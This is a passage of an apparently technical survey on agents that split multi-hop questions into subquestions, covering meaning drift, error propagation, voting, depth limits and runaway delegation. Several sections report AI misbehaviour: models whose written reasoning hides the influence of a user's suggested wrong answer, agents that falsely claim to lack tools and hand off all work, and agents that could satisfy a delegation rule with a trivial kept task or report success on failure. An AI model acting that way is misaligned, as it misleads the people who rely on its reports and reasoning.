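A correct answer to the last question is September 14, 1874, the date of the Battle of Liberty Place, a street battle in New Orleans. The Battle of New Orleans took place a few miles downriver from the city. The node at level 2 could therefore answer its question correctly and still return a date about 60 years too late.

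In a simple model, the risk of drift grows quickly with the number of splits. Suppose each split preserves its parent's meaning with probability *p*, independently of the others. A branch with *d* splits then preserves the original question's meaning with probability *p*^*d*. At *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 4, that is 81%. But the agent also has to combine answers from the other branches. A full binary tree of depth 4 has 15 splits, and the chance that all of them preserve the meaning is 0.95^15, or 46%.

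Real trees will not follow these figures exactly, because some changes are harmless and an agent may notice when an answer returned to the parent question makes no sense. But an agent that sees only the parent question cannot restore a word already dropped from it. Checking each split against its parent, as Kim and colleagues do, catches a large change at one level more easily than a series of small changes over several levels.

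Attempts to repair the wording can also fail repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues' system looks for words such as "this", "it" and "they" in a subquestion and has a model replace them with the missing names. Lee and Lim cite a success rate of 79.3% for this step. If a chain needs two such repairs and they succeed independently, both succeed 63% of the time. A check for pronouns would also miss a phrase such as "the performer", which led LogicRAG to the wrong cities.

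*THOR* (2026) proposes Drift@1, a measure of when a run first goes off course. For each question, it records the first hop at which the reasoning leaves its intended frame, or one more than the number of hops if that never happens. Drift@1 is the average of these numbers. For a three-hop question, the score is 2 if the reasoning first goes off course at the second hop and 4 if it never does. Higher is better, but questions with more hops can score higher, so averages are comparable only between systems that answer the same questions.

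### Planning in advance or asking one question at a time

The results from Lee and Lim suggest that an agent should write each subquestion only after it has the previous answer. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead argue in *Plan Before Search* for planning all the subquestions before the first search. They are concerned about agents that base each new query on the documents they have just read. If one document is only partly relevant, the next query follows its content, and the search moves further from the original question each time.

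Qian and colleagues trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to write an ordered list of subquestions and then work through it. They compared 12 versions with agents that search and summarise without a plan. The planning models' exact match on four multi-hop tests was 5.3 percentage points higher on average, with gains in all 12 comparisons. One of the agents without a plan had failed to train properly, which inflates the average gain. When they removed the training reward for keeping to the plan, scores fell by 1.7 points for one 3-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for another. They did not count how many queries drifted, so the evidence that the plan works by preventing drift is indirect.

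Both recommendations give the model a guide that keeps new subquestions from drifting. For Qian and colleagues, the guide is the plan. Lee and Lim's system writes subquestions one at a time, but it shows the model the original question each time, along with the earlier subquestions and their answers. Kang and Li's system does the same. A fixed plan full of unknown names is riskier, as is a search that follows only the latest document. A compromise is to plan early and revise the plan as answers arrive. *D²F-ReAG* (2026) does this by using each new finding it judges reliable to rewrite later subquestions.

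### How much a child should see

A child with a separate context depends on its parent's wording. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the link between an agent and its subagents as a prompt in ordinary language, with no formal contract guaranteeing that the prompt specifies the task correctly. The child may also be unable to consult its siblings. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, each subagent gets its own item, relevant excerpts and instructions on format, but cannot communicate with the others.

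A child can misread the right evidence if it has too little context. When Lee and Lim split a model's passages into separate sentences, F1 fell by 2.2 to 2.9 points on the three datasets, because a sentence such as "He won the Academy Award" no longer showed who "he" was. Putting the passage's subject in front of each sentence raised F1 by 1.6 to 3.2 points, almost back to the original level or slightly above it, but exact match on MuSiQue did not recover.

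Giving the child everything the parent has seen would prevent many of these misreadings, but it brings back the long contexts that separate nodes are meant to avoid. It also lets the child take hints from the parent's wording instead of working out its own answer. A 2023 experiment measured this trade-off.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions drawn equally from HotpotQA and three other tests. The model answered in three ways. In chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in one context. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered subquestions, still in one context. In factored decomposition, which resembles the method Ought tried with people, it wrote a list of subquestions and answered each in a fresh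 context. It then used those answers to update the list, repeating this until it could answer the original question.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also measured faithfulness, or how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. They cut the reasoning short to see how often the answer changed, planted mistakes in it, and added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned that remark in the reasoning they checked, so a fall in accuracy showed that something outside the written reasoning had influenced its answers.

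| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

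The last two columns are the most useful to compare because the model used subquestions in both. Separate contexts lowered overall accuracy by 3.8 points but cut the loss from a wrong suggestion by about two thirds, because a child that never sees the suggestion cannot follow it. Some loss remained, probably because the model saw the original question again when it wrote the final answer.

Unclear subquestions probably account for some of the lower accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions that made no sense without more context, fail to get an answer, and sometimes ask the same thing again, even though they had added examples to the prompt to discourage this. They did not measure how much these failures lowered accuracy, and the gap in a 2023 model is weak evidence about current models.

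*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model may have several lines of reasoning that each lead to the answer. Removing a step from one of them might then leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used that step. A low score on the shortening test is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears, though the suggestion test does not have this problem.

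*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) examines another risk of passing on too much context, which is that it may include conclusions the parent has since corrected. In one task, a child had to name the highest spending category. Every child received the full list of purchases. Some also received a correct note, "Dining leads", and others received that note plus up to 32 copies of an outdated one saying that groceries were highest.

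Four small Qwen3 models averaged 73.7% on tasks of this kind with 32 copies, compared with 71.5% with no notes and 94.8% with only the correct note. On versions of MuSiQue and HotpotQA, scores were 10.4 and 6.8 points higher with the selected note than with the full set. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, got most of the benefit. The larger two, with 4 and 8 billion, mostly ignored the outdated note when they also had the correct one. When they had only the outdated note, they followed it at least 90% of the time, even though the purchases in the input gave the right answer.

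These figures are a best case for selective handovers, because Hu and Ramachandran chose the correct note themselves and a real parent may be unable to identify which of its conclusions are right. The experiment also provides little evidence about the danger of passing on too little, since every child received a clear question and all the evidence it needed. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

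A parent can often state the purpose of a subquestion in a sentence or two. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes an ordinary subagent, which starts fresh, from a fork, which inherits everything. It recommends that instructions to a subagent include the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. In the running example, the parent could write: "Find the date on which the Battle of New Orleans began. We need the start of the whole series of engagements, not the best-known day." This instruction takes a few dozen tokens and removes the ambiguity without including the biography of Stanton Moore.

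### ReCAP and the return to the parent's plan

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RECAP* that agents working in one long sequence lose track of early plans, while agents that give each subtask its own context lose the connection between levels. Their system, ReCAP, keeps all the work in a shared transcript and shows the model its earlier plan again whenever it finishes a subtask.

On the running example, ReCAP would work as follows:

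1. The model writes down its reasoning and a full list of subtasks for the root: find the performer's birthplace, then find when the battle named after that city started.
2. It attempts only the first subtask. Since no single action can complete it, the model splits it into finding the performer of *III* and finding that person's birthplace.
3. The model searches for the performer, and the result, Stanton Moore, goes into the transcript.
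4. The program puts the latest reasoning and remaining subtasks for the birthplace question back at the end of the transcript. The model revises the list, which now says to find Stanton Moore's birthplace.
5. Once the model has found New Orleans and has nothing left to do at that level, the program puts back the root's reasoning and its remaining subtask. The model fills in the city and looks for the date on which the battle started.

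Planning ahead helps here because the model wrote "started" while it had the original question in front of it, and the program puts the word back when the model needs it. But the method depends on the quality of that plan. If the first list had contained "find the date of the battle", the program would have put back the same incomplete wording.

ReCAP also limits the transcript to the opening prompt, which contains the rules and a worked example, and a sliding window of recent exchanges, typically the latest 64. The program stores the current plan for each level outside the transcript, so deleting old exchanges does not delete the plans. It also repeats the task's rules every 10 model calls.

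Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared ReCAP with ReAct, which alternates reasoning, actions and their results in one sequence, and ADaPT, which runs subtasks in separate contexts. They used GPT-4o for most tests and GPT-4.1 for the coding test, and each agent had one attempt per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method completed.

| Test | Task | Steps | ReCAP | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
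| Robotouille, synchronous | Cooking, with immediate results | 10–57 | 70.0 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Robotouille, asynchronous | Cooking, with waiting times | 21–82 | 53.0 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 4–25 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 (GPT-3.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 5–257 | 44.8 | 39.6 | – |
| FEVER | Checking factual claims | 1–10 | 63.5 | 63.5 | – |

The biggest gains were on the long cooking tasks. In one run, the agent needed the cutting board for an onion, but a lettuce was on it. ReAct kept stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off again, while ReCAP returned to its plan and moved the lettuce. ReCAP also outscored ReAct by 23 to 30 points on three of the recipes with four other models. The coding result is harder to interpret because ReCAP ran on SWE-agent and ReAct ran on the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

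The improvement was expensive. Running the 134 ALFWorld tasks cost $118.40 with ReCAP and $37.89 with ReAct. One cheeseburger recipe took an average of 75 model calls and cost $7.77 per run.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same recipe to test which parts of ReCAP mattered. *ReCAP*, an earlier report on the system by Zhang, Chen and Xu, also gives *p*-values and results for shorter windows. A low *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference from the full version.

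| Version | Success (%) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, 128-message window | 80 | – |
| Puts back all earlier reasoning, not just the latest | 70 | 0.32 |
| Writes no reasoning | 60 | 0.14 |
| Leaves out earlier reasoning on return to the parent | 55 | 0.0098 |
| At most 5 levels | 70 | 0.32 |
| At most 4 levels | 60 | 0.14 |
| At most 3 levels | 10 | 0.00015 |
| At most 2 levels | 0 | 0.000012 |
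| 64-message window | 55 | 0.091 |
| 32-message window | 70 | 0.47 |
| 16-message window | 55 | 0.091 |

The limit on levels had by far the clearest effect. Trees for this recipe averaged 3.4 in depth, so a limit of two or three levels often stopped the model before it reached actions it could carry out. This shows that the model needs to split far enough, but provides little evidence about drift.

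ReCAP's closest test of whether returning to the parent's plan helps was to leave out the earlier reasoning, which cut success from 80% to 55% (*p* = 0.0098). A 64-message window produced the same drop, but with a *p*-value of 0.091, and the report does not explain the difference. The evidence that the reasoning helps is therefore weaker than the first *p*-value suggests. The window results also do not show that shorter windows are harmless, since a real 25-point loss would matter a great deal. No version removed the parent's plan entirely, so ReCAP's main idea was not tested directly.

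Most of these tasks also make drift easier to detect than question answering does. In the cooking tests, the environment lists the valid actions and reports when the agent tries an invalid one, so the agent often learns quickly that its plan has gone wrong. A search engine gives no such signal. If an agent searches for the date of a battle in New Orleans, it gets a real date for a real battle and has no obvious reason to revisit its plan.

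FEVER is the closest of the five to multi-hop question answering, since the agent searches Wikipedia to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. ReCAP and ReAct tied on a sample of 200 claims. Most claims took fewer than 10 actions and needed little splitting, so ReCAP had few chances to help by returning to an earlier plan. Neither the tie nor the gains in cooking show whether ReCAP would help in a deep question tree.

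## How wrong intermediate answers spread through the tree

A question tree can fail even when every subquestion is the right one to ask. In error propagation, a node returns a wrong answer and later nodes use it as a premise, so one mistake near the bottom of the tree can make the final answer wrong.

### How errors add up

Suppose each node gives the right answer with probability *p*, and the tree succeeds only if all *n* nodes are right. If the errors are independent, the tree succeeds with probability *p*^*n*, shown as a percentage in the table.

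| Chance that a node is right | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 7 nodes | 15 nodes | 31 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 66 | 48 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 81 | 70 | 46 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 86 | 73 |

A full binary tree of depth 2 has seven nodes, so at 90% accuracy per node it would fail more often than it succeeds. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need 98.5% accuracy per node.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that no later step corrects a wrong answer, and that the final answer depends on every node. All three assumptions fail in practice, mostly in ways that make real trees more reliable than the formula predicts.

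Errors within a tree are not independent, because some questions are harder than others at every node. Suppose nodes are always right on half of the questions and right 80% of the time on the other half. Average node accuracy is 90%, but a seven-node tree succeeds on 60% of questions, compared with 48% if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer trees. But if *p* is estimated from easy early nodes and the later ones are harder, perhaps because of context rot, the tree will do worse than *p*^*n*.

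Many systems also try to correct wrong answers. *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the parent question directly if a child's answer doesn't help answer it. At each hop, *THOR* checks whether the evidence mentions the person or thing in the subquestion, whether the answer is of the expected type, and whether the evidence supports the answer. If a check fails, the system searches again or rewrites the subquestion, and after three retries it can revise the whole plan. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, replacing the planner with one that could not make repairs lowered exact match on MuSiQue by 20.1 points. The replacement was also simpler in other ways, so the repairs may explain only part of the drop.

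Corrections can raise the chance of success above *p*^*n*, but new evidence can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. Once the models could search, they got wrong, on average, 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. GPT-4o also omitted the key substance in its previous partial answer from 47.2% of its second searches. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as models correcting a weak first guess, but the measure does not distinguish between dropping a bad guess and dropping a good one.

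Finally, a tree can produce the right final answer even when some intermediate answers are missing or wrong. On questions that a model could not answer from memory, accuracy in the chemistry study averaged 77.9% when the agent found evidence for every hop and 49.2% when it missed at least one. On one three-hop question, the agent never found the molecule in the middle of the chain but still gave the right final answer, a coordination polymer. Models can fill such gaps from memory. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5 frequently supplied bridge entities it had never retrieved and answered 25.0% of their MuSiQue questions correctly without searching. A wrong intermediate answer can also leave the final answer unchanged. For example, if two people were born 20 years apart, getting one birth date wrong by a year does not change who is older.

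### A wrong chain with no contradictions

A wrong bridge entity can be harder to notice than a missing answer because the resulting chain can still be complete and convincing. Suppose a search for the album *III* first returned an album of the same name by another musician, who was born in Baltimore. The musician is invented, but the Battle of Baltimore is real.

| Subquestion | Correct chain | Wrong chain |
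|---|---|---|
| Who is the performer of *III*? | Stanton Moore | The other musician |
| What is that person's birthplace? | New Orleans | Baltimore |
| When did the battle of that city start? | December 14, 1814 | September 12, 1814 |

A passage supports each answer in the wrong chain, and the last two answers are correct for the questions the agent asked. The final date is also plausible, since both battles were part of the War of 1812.

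The three checks in *THOR* would not catch this error, because the evidence mentions *III*, the answer is a person, and the passage supports it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their system, which records whether a node has an answer but not whether several bridge entities fit. Their system rarely answers without evidence. It declined to answer 49 of 50 questions that they had altered to make unanswerable, but in this example there is good evidence for the wrong musician.

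An agent is more likely to notice the mistake if the wrong entity makes a later search fail. If the other musician came from a town with no battle named after it, the last search would find nothing, and the agent would have a reason to recheck its earlier answers. Wrong answers that closely resemble the right one are therefore the most dangerous, because later searches are more likely to return a result.

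Astaraki and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call a distractor latch, in which an agent keeps searching for a similar but wrong group of substances. In one example, the agent was given a description of one class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal atom) and had to identify another class that helps to adjust a catalyst alongside it. An early search found a passage that named both classes. The correct answer was N-heterocyclic carbenes, but the agent's later searches focused on phosphines, which belong to the class already described in the question, and it gave those as its answer.

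Accuracy averaged 30.9% in runs with a distractor latch and 84.8% in runs without one. The latch probably did not cause the whole difference, because a hard question can lead to both a bad search and a wrong answer. A language model assigned the latch labels by comparing the retrieved passages with the known chain of answers.

### Errors in synthesis

Even if every child returns the right answer, the parent can combine them incorrectly. Astaraki and colleagues call a wrong answer a composition failure if the right one appeared in the retrieved evidence but the model named something else, answered too vaguely or merged several things into one. On average, 87.3% of wrong answers were composition failures. When they excluded runs that had missed any hop, the figure was 58.6%. This appears to be a share of all wrong answers, but their wording is slightly ambiguous.

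On that reading, the agents had complete evidence but failed at synthesis on roughly 11% of all questions, since they got about 19% wrong overall. The 11% figure measures the reliability of synthesis better than 58.6% does, because the share of errors also depends on how good the search is. An agent that often misses evidence will have a smaller share of composition failures, even if it is no better at synthesis. GPT-5 had the smallest share of the 11 models, at 71.8% before the exclusion, but it also missed a hop most often, on 29% of questions.

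Some composition failures come from imprecise answers. One question asked for a field of study, and the agent found a passage that mentioned the correct answer, uranium chemistry. But another passage mentioned "actinide chemists", and the agent answered "actinide chemistry", which is a broader field. A person might accept the broader answer as a final answer, but at an intermediate node it could send the next search to the wrong articles.

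Other failures counted as composition failures may have occurred because the model could no longer see a passage it needed, not because it failed at synthesis. At each step, the model saw all 10 passages from its latest search but at most two from each earlier search, so a passage found at the first step could have disappeared from the context before the model wrote its final answer.

In a separate test, Astaraki and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the models every passage they needed at the start and not letting them search. The models still got 31% of the questions wrong on average. Even a four-hop question came with only about 750 tokens of evidence, so context rot is unlikely to explain these errors.

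Much of the difficulty came from the models answering too quickly. The table shows how their accuracy (%) changed when they reasoned step by step over the same passages or searched for evidence one step at a time.

| Model | All passages, usual prompt | All passages, step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard mode | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
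| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

Under the usual prompt, GPT-4o wrote an average of only 10 tokens, little more than the answer. These are older models answering questions in one field, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer ones. But the comparison suggests that an agent should let the model write out its reasoning at the synthesis step, even if the subanswers seem to contain everything it needs.

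### Combining answers in pairs or all at once

A parent with several children can combine their answers in one step or work through them two at a time. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on 400 questions they built from MuSiQue facts. Each question required two to five pieces of information. The researchers gave the system the correct subquestions and kept the searches and the reading of each branch the same, so only the final combination differed.

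Combining answers in pairs gave an exact match of 98.5%, compared with 71.0% for combining them all at once. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 24 to 31 points. The methods should be almost identical when there are only two answers, so most of the gap presumably comes from questions with three to five answers.

Adding steps can make a tree more reliable if each step becomes much easier. Combining five answers in pairs takes four steps instead of one, but the result is consistent with the *p*^*n* formula because *p* differs between the two kinds of step. Pairwise combination scored 97% on the questions with five pieces of information, so each of its four steps must have been right more than 99% of the time on average.

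The problem seems to come from combining the branches, not from how many there are. When the model wrote its own subquestions, letting it create more than two at a time did not significantly change average accuracy.

The result has limited relevance to ordinary multi-hop benchmarks, since none of the 1,000 MuSiQue questions that Kim and colleagues sampled required a node to combine three or more answers directly. It matters more for broad research questions, such as a comparison of five companies. Combining answers two at a time also takes longer, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

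### Voting between trees

An agent can guard against a mistake in one tree by building several and choosing the most common answer. Kim and colleagues tried this on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with GPT-4o mini. They had the model split each question in up to three ways, ran each version separately and took a majority vote, using a language model to break ties. Exact match rose from 37.4% with one version to 38.3% with two and 39.0% with three. Three versions answered 16 more questions correctly than one did, and cost 2.6 times as much.

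Kim and colleagues conclude that bad initial splits rarely affect the final answer, because the system leaves a subquestion unanswered if it cannot find evidence. Another possible explanation is that the trees often make the same mistakes, since they use the same model, search engine and documents. If a search for *III* always returns the wrong album first, all three trees will probably choose the wrong musician, and the vote will be unanimous.

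Voting on complete trees also relies on unreliable votes, since each tree here was right only 37.4% of the time. If three such trees erred independently and their wrong answers always agreed, a majority vote would lower accuracy to 31.5%. Voting can still help at this accuracy if the wrong answers differ, because the right answer may then be the most common one even if most trees are wrong.

Shi and colleagues use voting in two places. Their system generates five candidate trees and chooses one with the most common depth and number of nodes. It then samples several answers at each node and keeps the most frequent. With GPT-4o mini, it averaged 52.3% exact match on 200 questions from each of three multi-hop tests, compared with 46.3% for the next-best method. The system also rewrites searches and retries failed nodes, so these scores do not measure the benefit of voting alone. Choosing a tree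 by its shape is a weak check, because two trees with the same depth and number of nodes can contain entirely different questions.

### Correcting errors at every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that voting on very small steps can keep a long task free of errors. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

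Each model call in MAKER chooses a single move, given the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. MAKER keeps sampling answers until one is ahead of every other by *k* votes. It also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues found that about 1 in 1,000 of GPT-4.1 mini's short answers were wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 of its answers over roughly 700 tokens, often because the reasoning in the long answers had become confused and circular.

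If each sample is right with probability *p* and all the wrong samples agree, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

This formula works only if *p* is above 0.5 and the samples are independent. At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, the right answer wins 99.86% of the time. Voting at every node would raise a seven-node tree's success rate from 48% to 99%, using about 3.7 samples per node on average. At *p* = 0.999, voting with *k* = 3 would raise a system's chance of making a million moves without an error from practically zero to 99.9%.

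Voting depends on keeping the steps small. If each call had to make several moves, fewer samples would be entirely correct, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for a reliable vote would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. The same reasoning suggests that voting at each node of a question tree should work better than voting on the final answers of complete trees, at least when the nodes' errors are independent.

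Even in this puzzle, the errors were not entirely independent. One move needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread the position. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one at the top and proposed the same illegal move. The right move eventually won, but it would have lost if the misreading had been more common than the correct reading.

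### When the agent has to find its own decomposition

MAKER's success does not transfer directly to question trees, because its puzzle was already broken into steps. Each call was given a way to choose the next move, and the only other information it needed was the position of the disks. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether models can devise one.

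Voting is harder when an agent has to devise a plan. Each move in the puzzle has one correct answer, which MAKER can recognise by exact match. A question can have several good splits, and two samples may word the same subquestion differently, so the system needs some way to judge whether they agree. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the model's accuracy on a sample of moves before the full run, because they already knew the correct moves. A developer could do the same with benchmark questions, but an agent facing a new research question has no answer key.

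Meyerson and colleagues ran a small test in which GPT-4.1 mini had to find its own way to break down the multiplication of two five- or six-digit numbers. The model split each problem into two simpler ones, proposed a way to combine the results, and repeated this to a fixed maximum depth. The system chose the splits, answers and combinations by vote. With enough votes, it solved all of the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above the model's scores when it worked alone.

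This shows that voting can help when the model writes the plan, but multiplication is unusually well suited to it. Textbooks teach its standard methods, every valid split leads to the same product, and the problem contains all the necessary information. A question tree also depends on what the agent finds. Sampling the model again can correct a random misreading of a date, but it cannot supply a passage that the search missed.

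Voting at each node is therefore most promising for small, well-defined jobs, such as extracting a date from the right article or comparing two numbers. Votes on a bridge entity need to draw on different evidence, for example from differently worded searches. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts and using different models to make shared errors less likely. In the Baltimore example, a second search might reveal that two albums are called *III*. But both performers come from cities with a battle named after them, so voting could not establish which album the person asking had in mind.

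## Why some question trees end without an answer

A run can end with no answer, or with one the program cannot use, in five ways. These may look alike to the user, but they have different causes, and one of them is the correct result.

| Ending | What happens | Example with the question about *III* |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | The text outgrows the context window | Long articles about New Orleans push out the original question |
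| Limit reached | The program stops the agent at a maximum depth, number of steps or running time | The agent has found New Orleans but has no searches left |
| Endless delegation | Each agent hands its whole task to a copy of itself | Every agent asks a new one when the battle started, and none of them searches |
| Lost answer | The agent finds the answer but does not return it in a usable form | The date is in the agent's notes, but the reply contains only a plan |
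| Justified refusal | The agent reports that the evidence is missing | No available document names the performer |

An agent that delegates endlessly usually stops only when it reaches a limit, so its log may show the same error as the log of an agent that was close to an answer when it reached the limit. A higher limit can let the second agent finish, but the first will just delegate for longer.

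### When declining is a success

A node succeeds when it justifiably declines to answer, because other nodes depend on its result. If the node looking for the performer of *III* returns "not found", its parent can reword the search or report the gap. A guess would hide the gap from the parent and, if wrong, could introduce errors into other nodes' answers.

The parent has to be able to tell a refusal from other results. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test questions, the model must return an empty list if nothing matches. An empty list then means that the model searched and found no matches, but an empty reply from a child that crashed doesn't show whether any matches exist. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) avoids this confusion by running each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, which ends with a status number (0 for success, higher for failure) and can send an explanation through a separate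 error channel. The parent can then retry, skip the subquestion or pass the problem to its own parent. But the model chooses the status, so an agent that mistakes a failure for a success still returns 0.

### What a depth limit guarantees

A depth limit guarantees that a question tree will stop if every node has a finite number of children and finishes its own work. The root can have *d* levels of splitting below it, its children can have *d* − 1, and so on down to nodes with 0, which cannot split.

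The process is guaranteed to stop, but it can stop without an answer at the root. Suppose the limit is 1 and the agent splits the running example into the birthplace question and the battle question. The birthplace question needs another split, which the limit forbids, so its node returns "no answer". The agent then doesn't know which city to search for in the battle question. The process ends after three nodes without finding the date.

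A program can also switch to a simpler method at the depth limit. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a recursive call at the maximum depth becomes a single call to a plain language model. The parent still gets a reply, but from a weaker method, on a task the parent had classified as too hard for a single call.

The depth limit may also be too loose to control costs. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* defaults to three levels but sets no fixed cap on how many subagents an agent can launch. With 10 subagents per agent, three levels allow 1,111 agents, and with 100 they allow just over a million. Nous Research's Hermes agent leaves nested delegation off by default, according to its guide *delegation patterns*. Hermes runs up to 10 subagents at a time, but users can raise that number as high as they like.

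A limit on each agent's steps doesn't limit the total for the tree, because agents can launch more agents. In one of Ke's trial runs, an agent with 8 turns had to search 1,000 files. It launched 10 copies, some of which launched more, for a total of 36 agents. If each had 8 turns, the tree had 288.

A shared budget keeps the tree from growing without limit. Suppose the root starts with *B* model calls, uses at least one, and divides the rest among its children, which do the same. The tree can then have at most *B* nodes, however it branches. The root may still go unanswered, because combining its children's answers is the last step, and the budget may have run out by then.

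One precaution is to reserve some of the budget for synthesis. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes EvidenceLoop, a system that makes a final attempt to answer from its collected evidence if its search rounds end without a result. With the model DeepSeek-R1, it answered 25.0% of 200 questions correctly, compared with 20.0% for a standard agent. EvidenceLoop also runs three searches in parallel for up to three rounds, so the gain may come from the extra searching. A 5-point difference on 200 questions could also be due to chance.

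### How often agents delegate without end

In *ReDel*, Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2024) measured endless delegation in a system whose agents decide when to create subagents. In the logs, they found agents that passed on their whole task without doing any of it. Typically, an agent wrongly decided that it lacked the necessary tools and assumed that its subagent would have them. The subagent could make the same mistake, and the chain continued until it reached the depth limit or ran out of time.

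The opposite problem also occurred, with one agent taking on too much work itself. The agent filled its context window with search results, often lost the original task when the program cut old text, and sometimes returned a summary of whatever remained.

The table gives the percentage of runs with each pattern. FanOutQA, where agents gather facts from many Wikipedia articles, is the closest of the three tests to a question tree. In TravelPlanner, agents plan trips, and in WebArena, they carry out tasks on websites.

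| Pattern | Model | FanOutQA | TravelPlanner | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless delegation | GPT-4o | 11.3 | 0.5 | 44.8 |
| Endless delegation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.1 | 0 | 17.7 |
| Too little delegation | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 41.1 | 31.3 |
| Too little delegation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.8 | 96.7 | 54.6 |

These rates are rough because they rely only on the shape of the tree. Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch counted any chain of three or more agents with at most one child each as endless delegation, and any tree of one or two agents as too little delegation. But a chain can include an agent that has done useful work, such as finding the performer of *III* before asking a child for the rest, and an easy task may need only two agents.

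Delegation still helped overall. On FanOutQA, GPT-4o's judged accuracy was 49.4% with subagents and 39.4% without them. The stronger model delegated more and fell into endless delegation more often, but two models from before 2025 are too few to establish a trend.

### A rule that each agent must keep some work

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) proposes a rule against endless delegation. LCM, or Lossless Context Management, is a system that manages an agent's memory and its subagents. Before a subagent can create another subagent, it must state what it is handing over and what it will still do itself. If it would keep nothing, the program rejects the request and tells it to do the work directly. In the running example, the agent with the birthplace question could hand over "find the performer of *III*" and keep "find that person's birthplace".

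According to Ehrlich and Blackman, the rule guarantees that delegation ends and makes a depth limit unnecessary, because each agent passes on less than it received. The argument for depth limits is similar, but there a program only has to check that a whole number has fallen by one. LCM's agents describe their responsibilities in ordinary language, so it is harder to check that those have shrunk.

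An agent could satisfy the rule by keeping a trivial task for itself. For example, it might hand over "find when the battle started" and keep "check the format of the date". Its child could write the same two lines, and so could every agent after it, each passing on the actual question unchanged. Ehrlich and Blackman do not explain how the program would detect that the kept task is trivial. Another language model could review what each agent keeps and would probably catch this example, but it could miss others.

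A question tree can go on forever even if each subquestion is smaller than its parent. A task that halves at each level never reaches zero. An agent surveying everything written about a battle could keep one source and delegate the others, and if its descendants kept finding new sources, the list would never run out. Proving that a tree ends requires a quantity that falls at each level and can fall only a finite number of times.

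The rule also exempts the root, which is harmless because there is only one, and read-only agents, which cannot create subagents. The exception for parallel tasks is riskier. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that splitting work among siblings does not create a chain, but siblings can have children of their own. LCM has a tool that launches a subagent for each item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway recursion with this tool, probably because each level worked on smaller units, such as the files within a software project, though the program does not require the units to shrink.

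LCM's evaluation on OOLONG also showed no runaway delegation, but this is weak evidence that the rule works. On OOLONG, LCM mainly sends list entries to single model calls that cannot delegate, and the evaluation did not compare results with the rule switched off.

The rule is still useful because it makes an agent consider whether it could do the work itself, which is the judgement that failed in ReDel, but it should only supplement a numerical limit. LCM does have a firm guarantee for its summaries, because the program cuts the text if the model twice fails to shorten it. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes recording a scope, a completion criterion and a resource budget for each delegated task. The budget is the easiest of these to turn into a guarantee, provided the program enforces it and subtracts each child's share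 from its parent's budget.

### Runaway calls and lost answers

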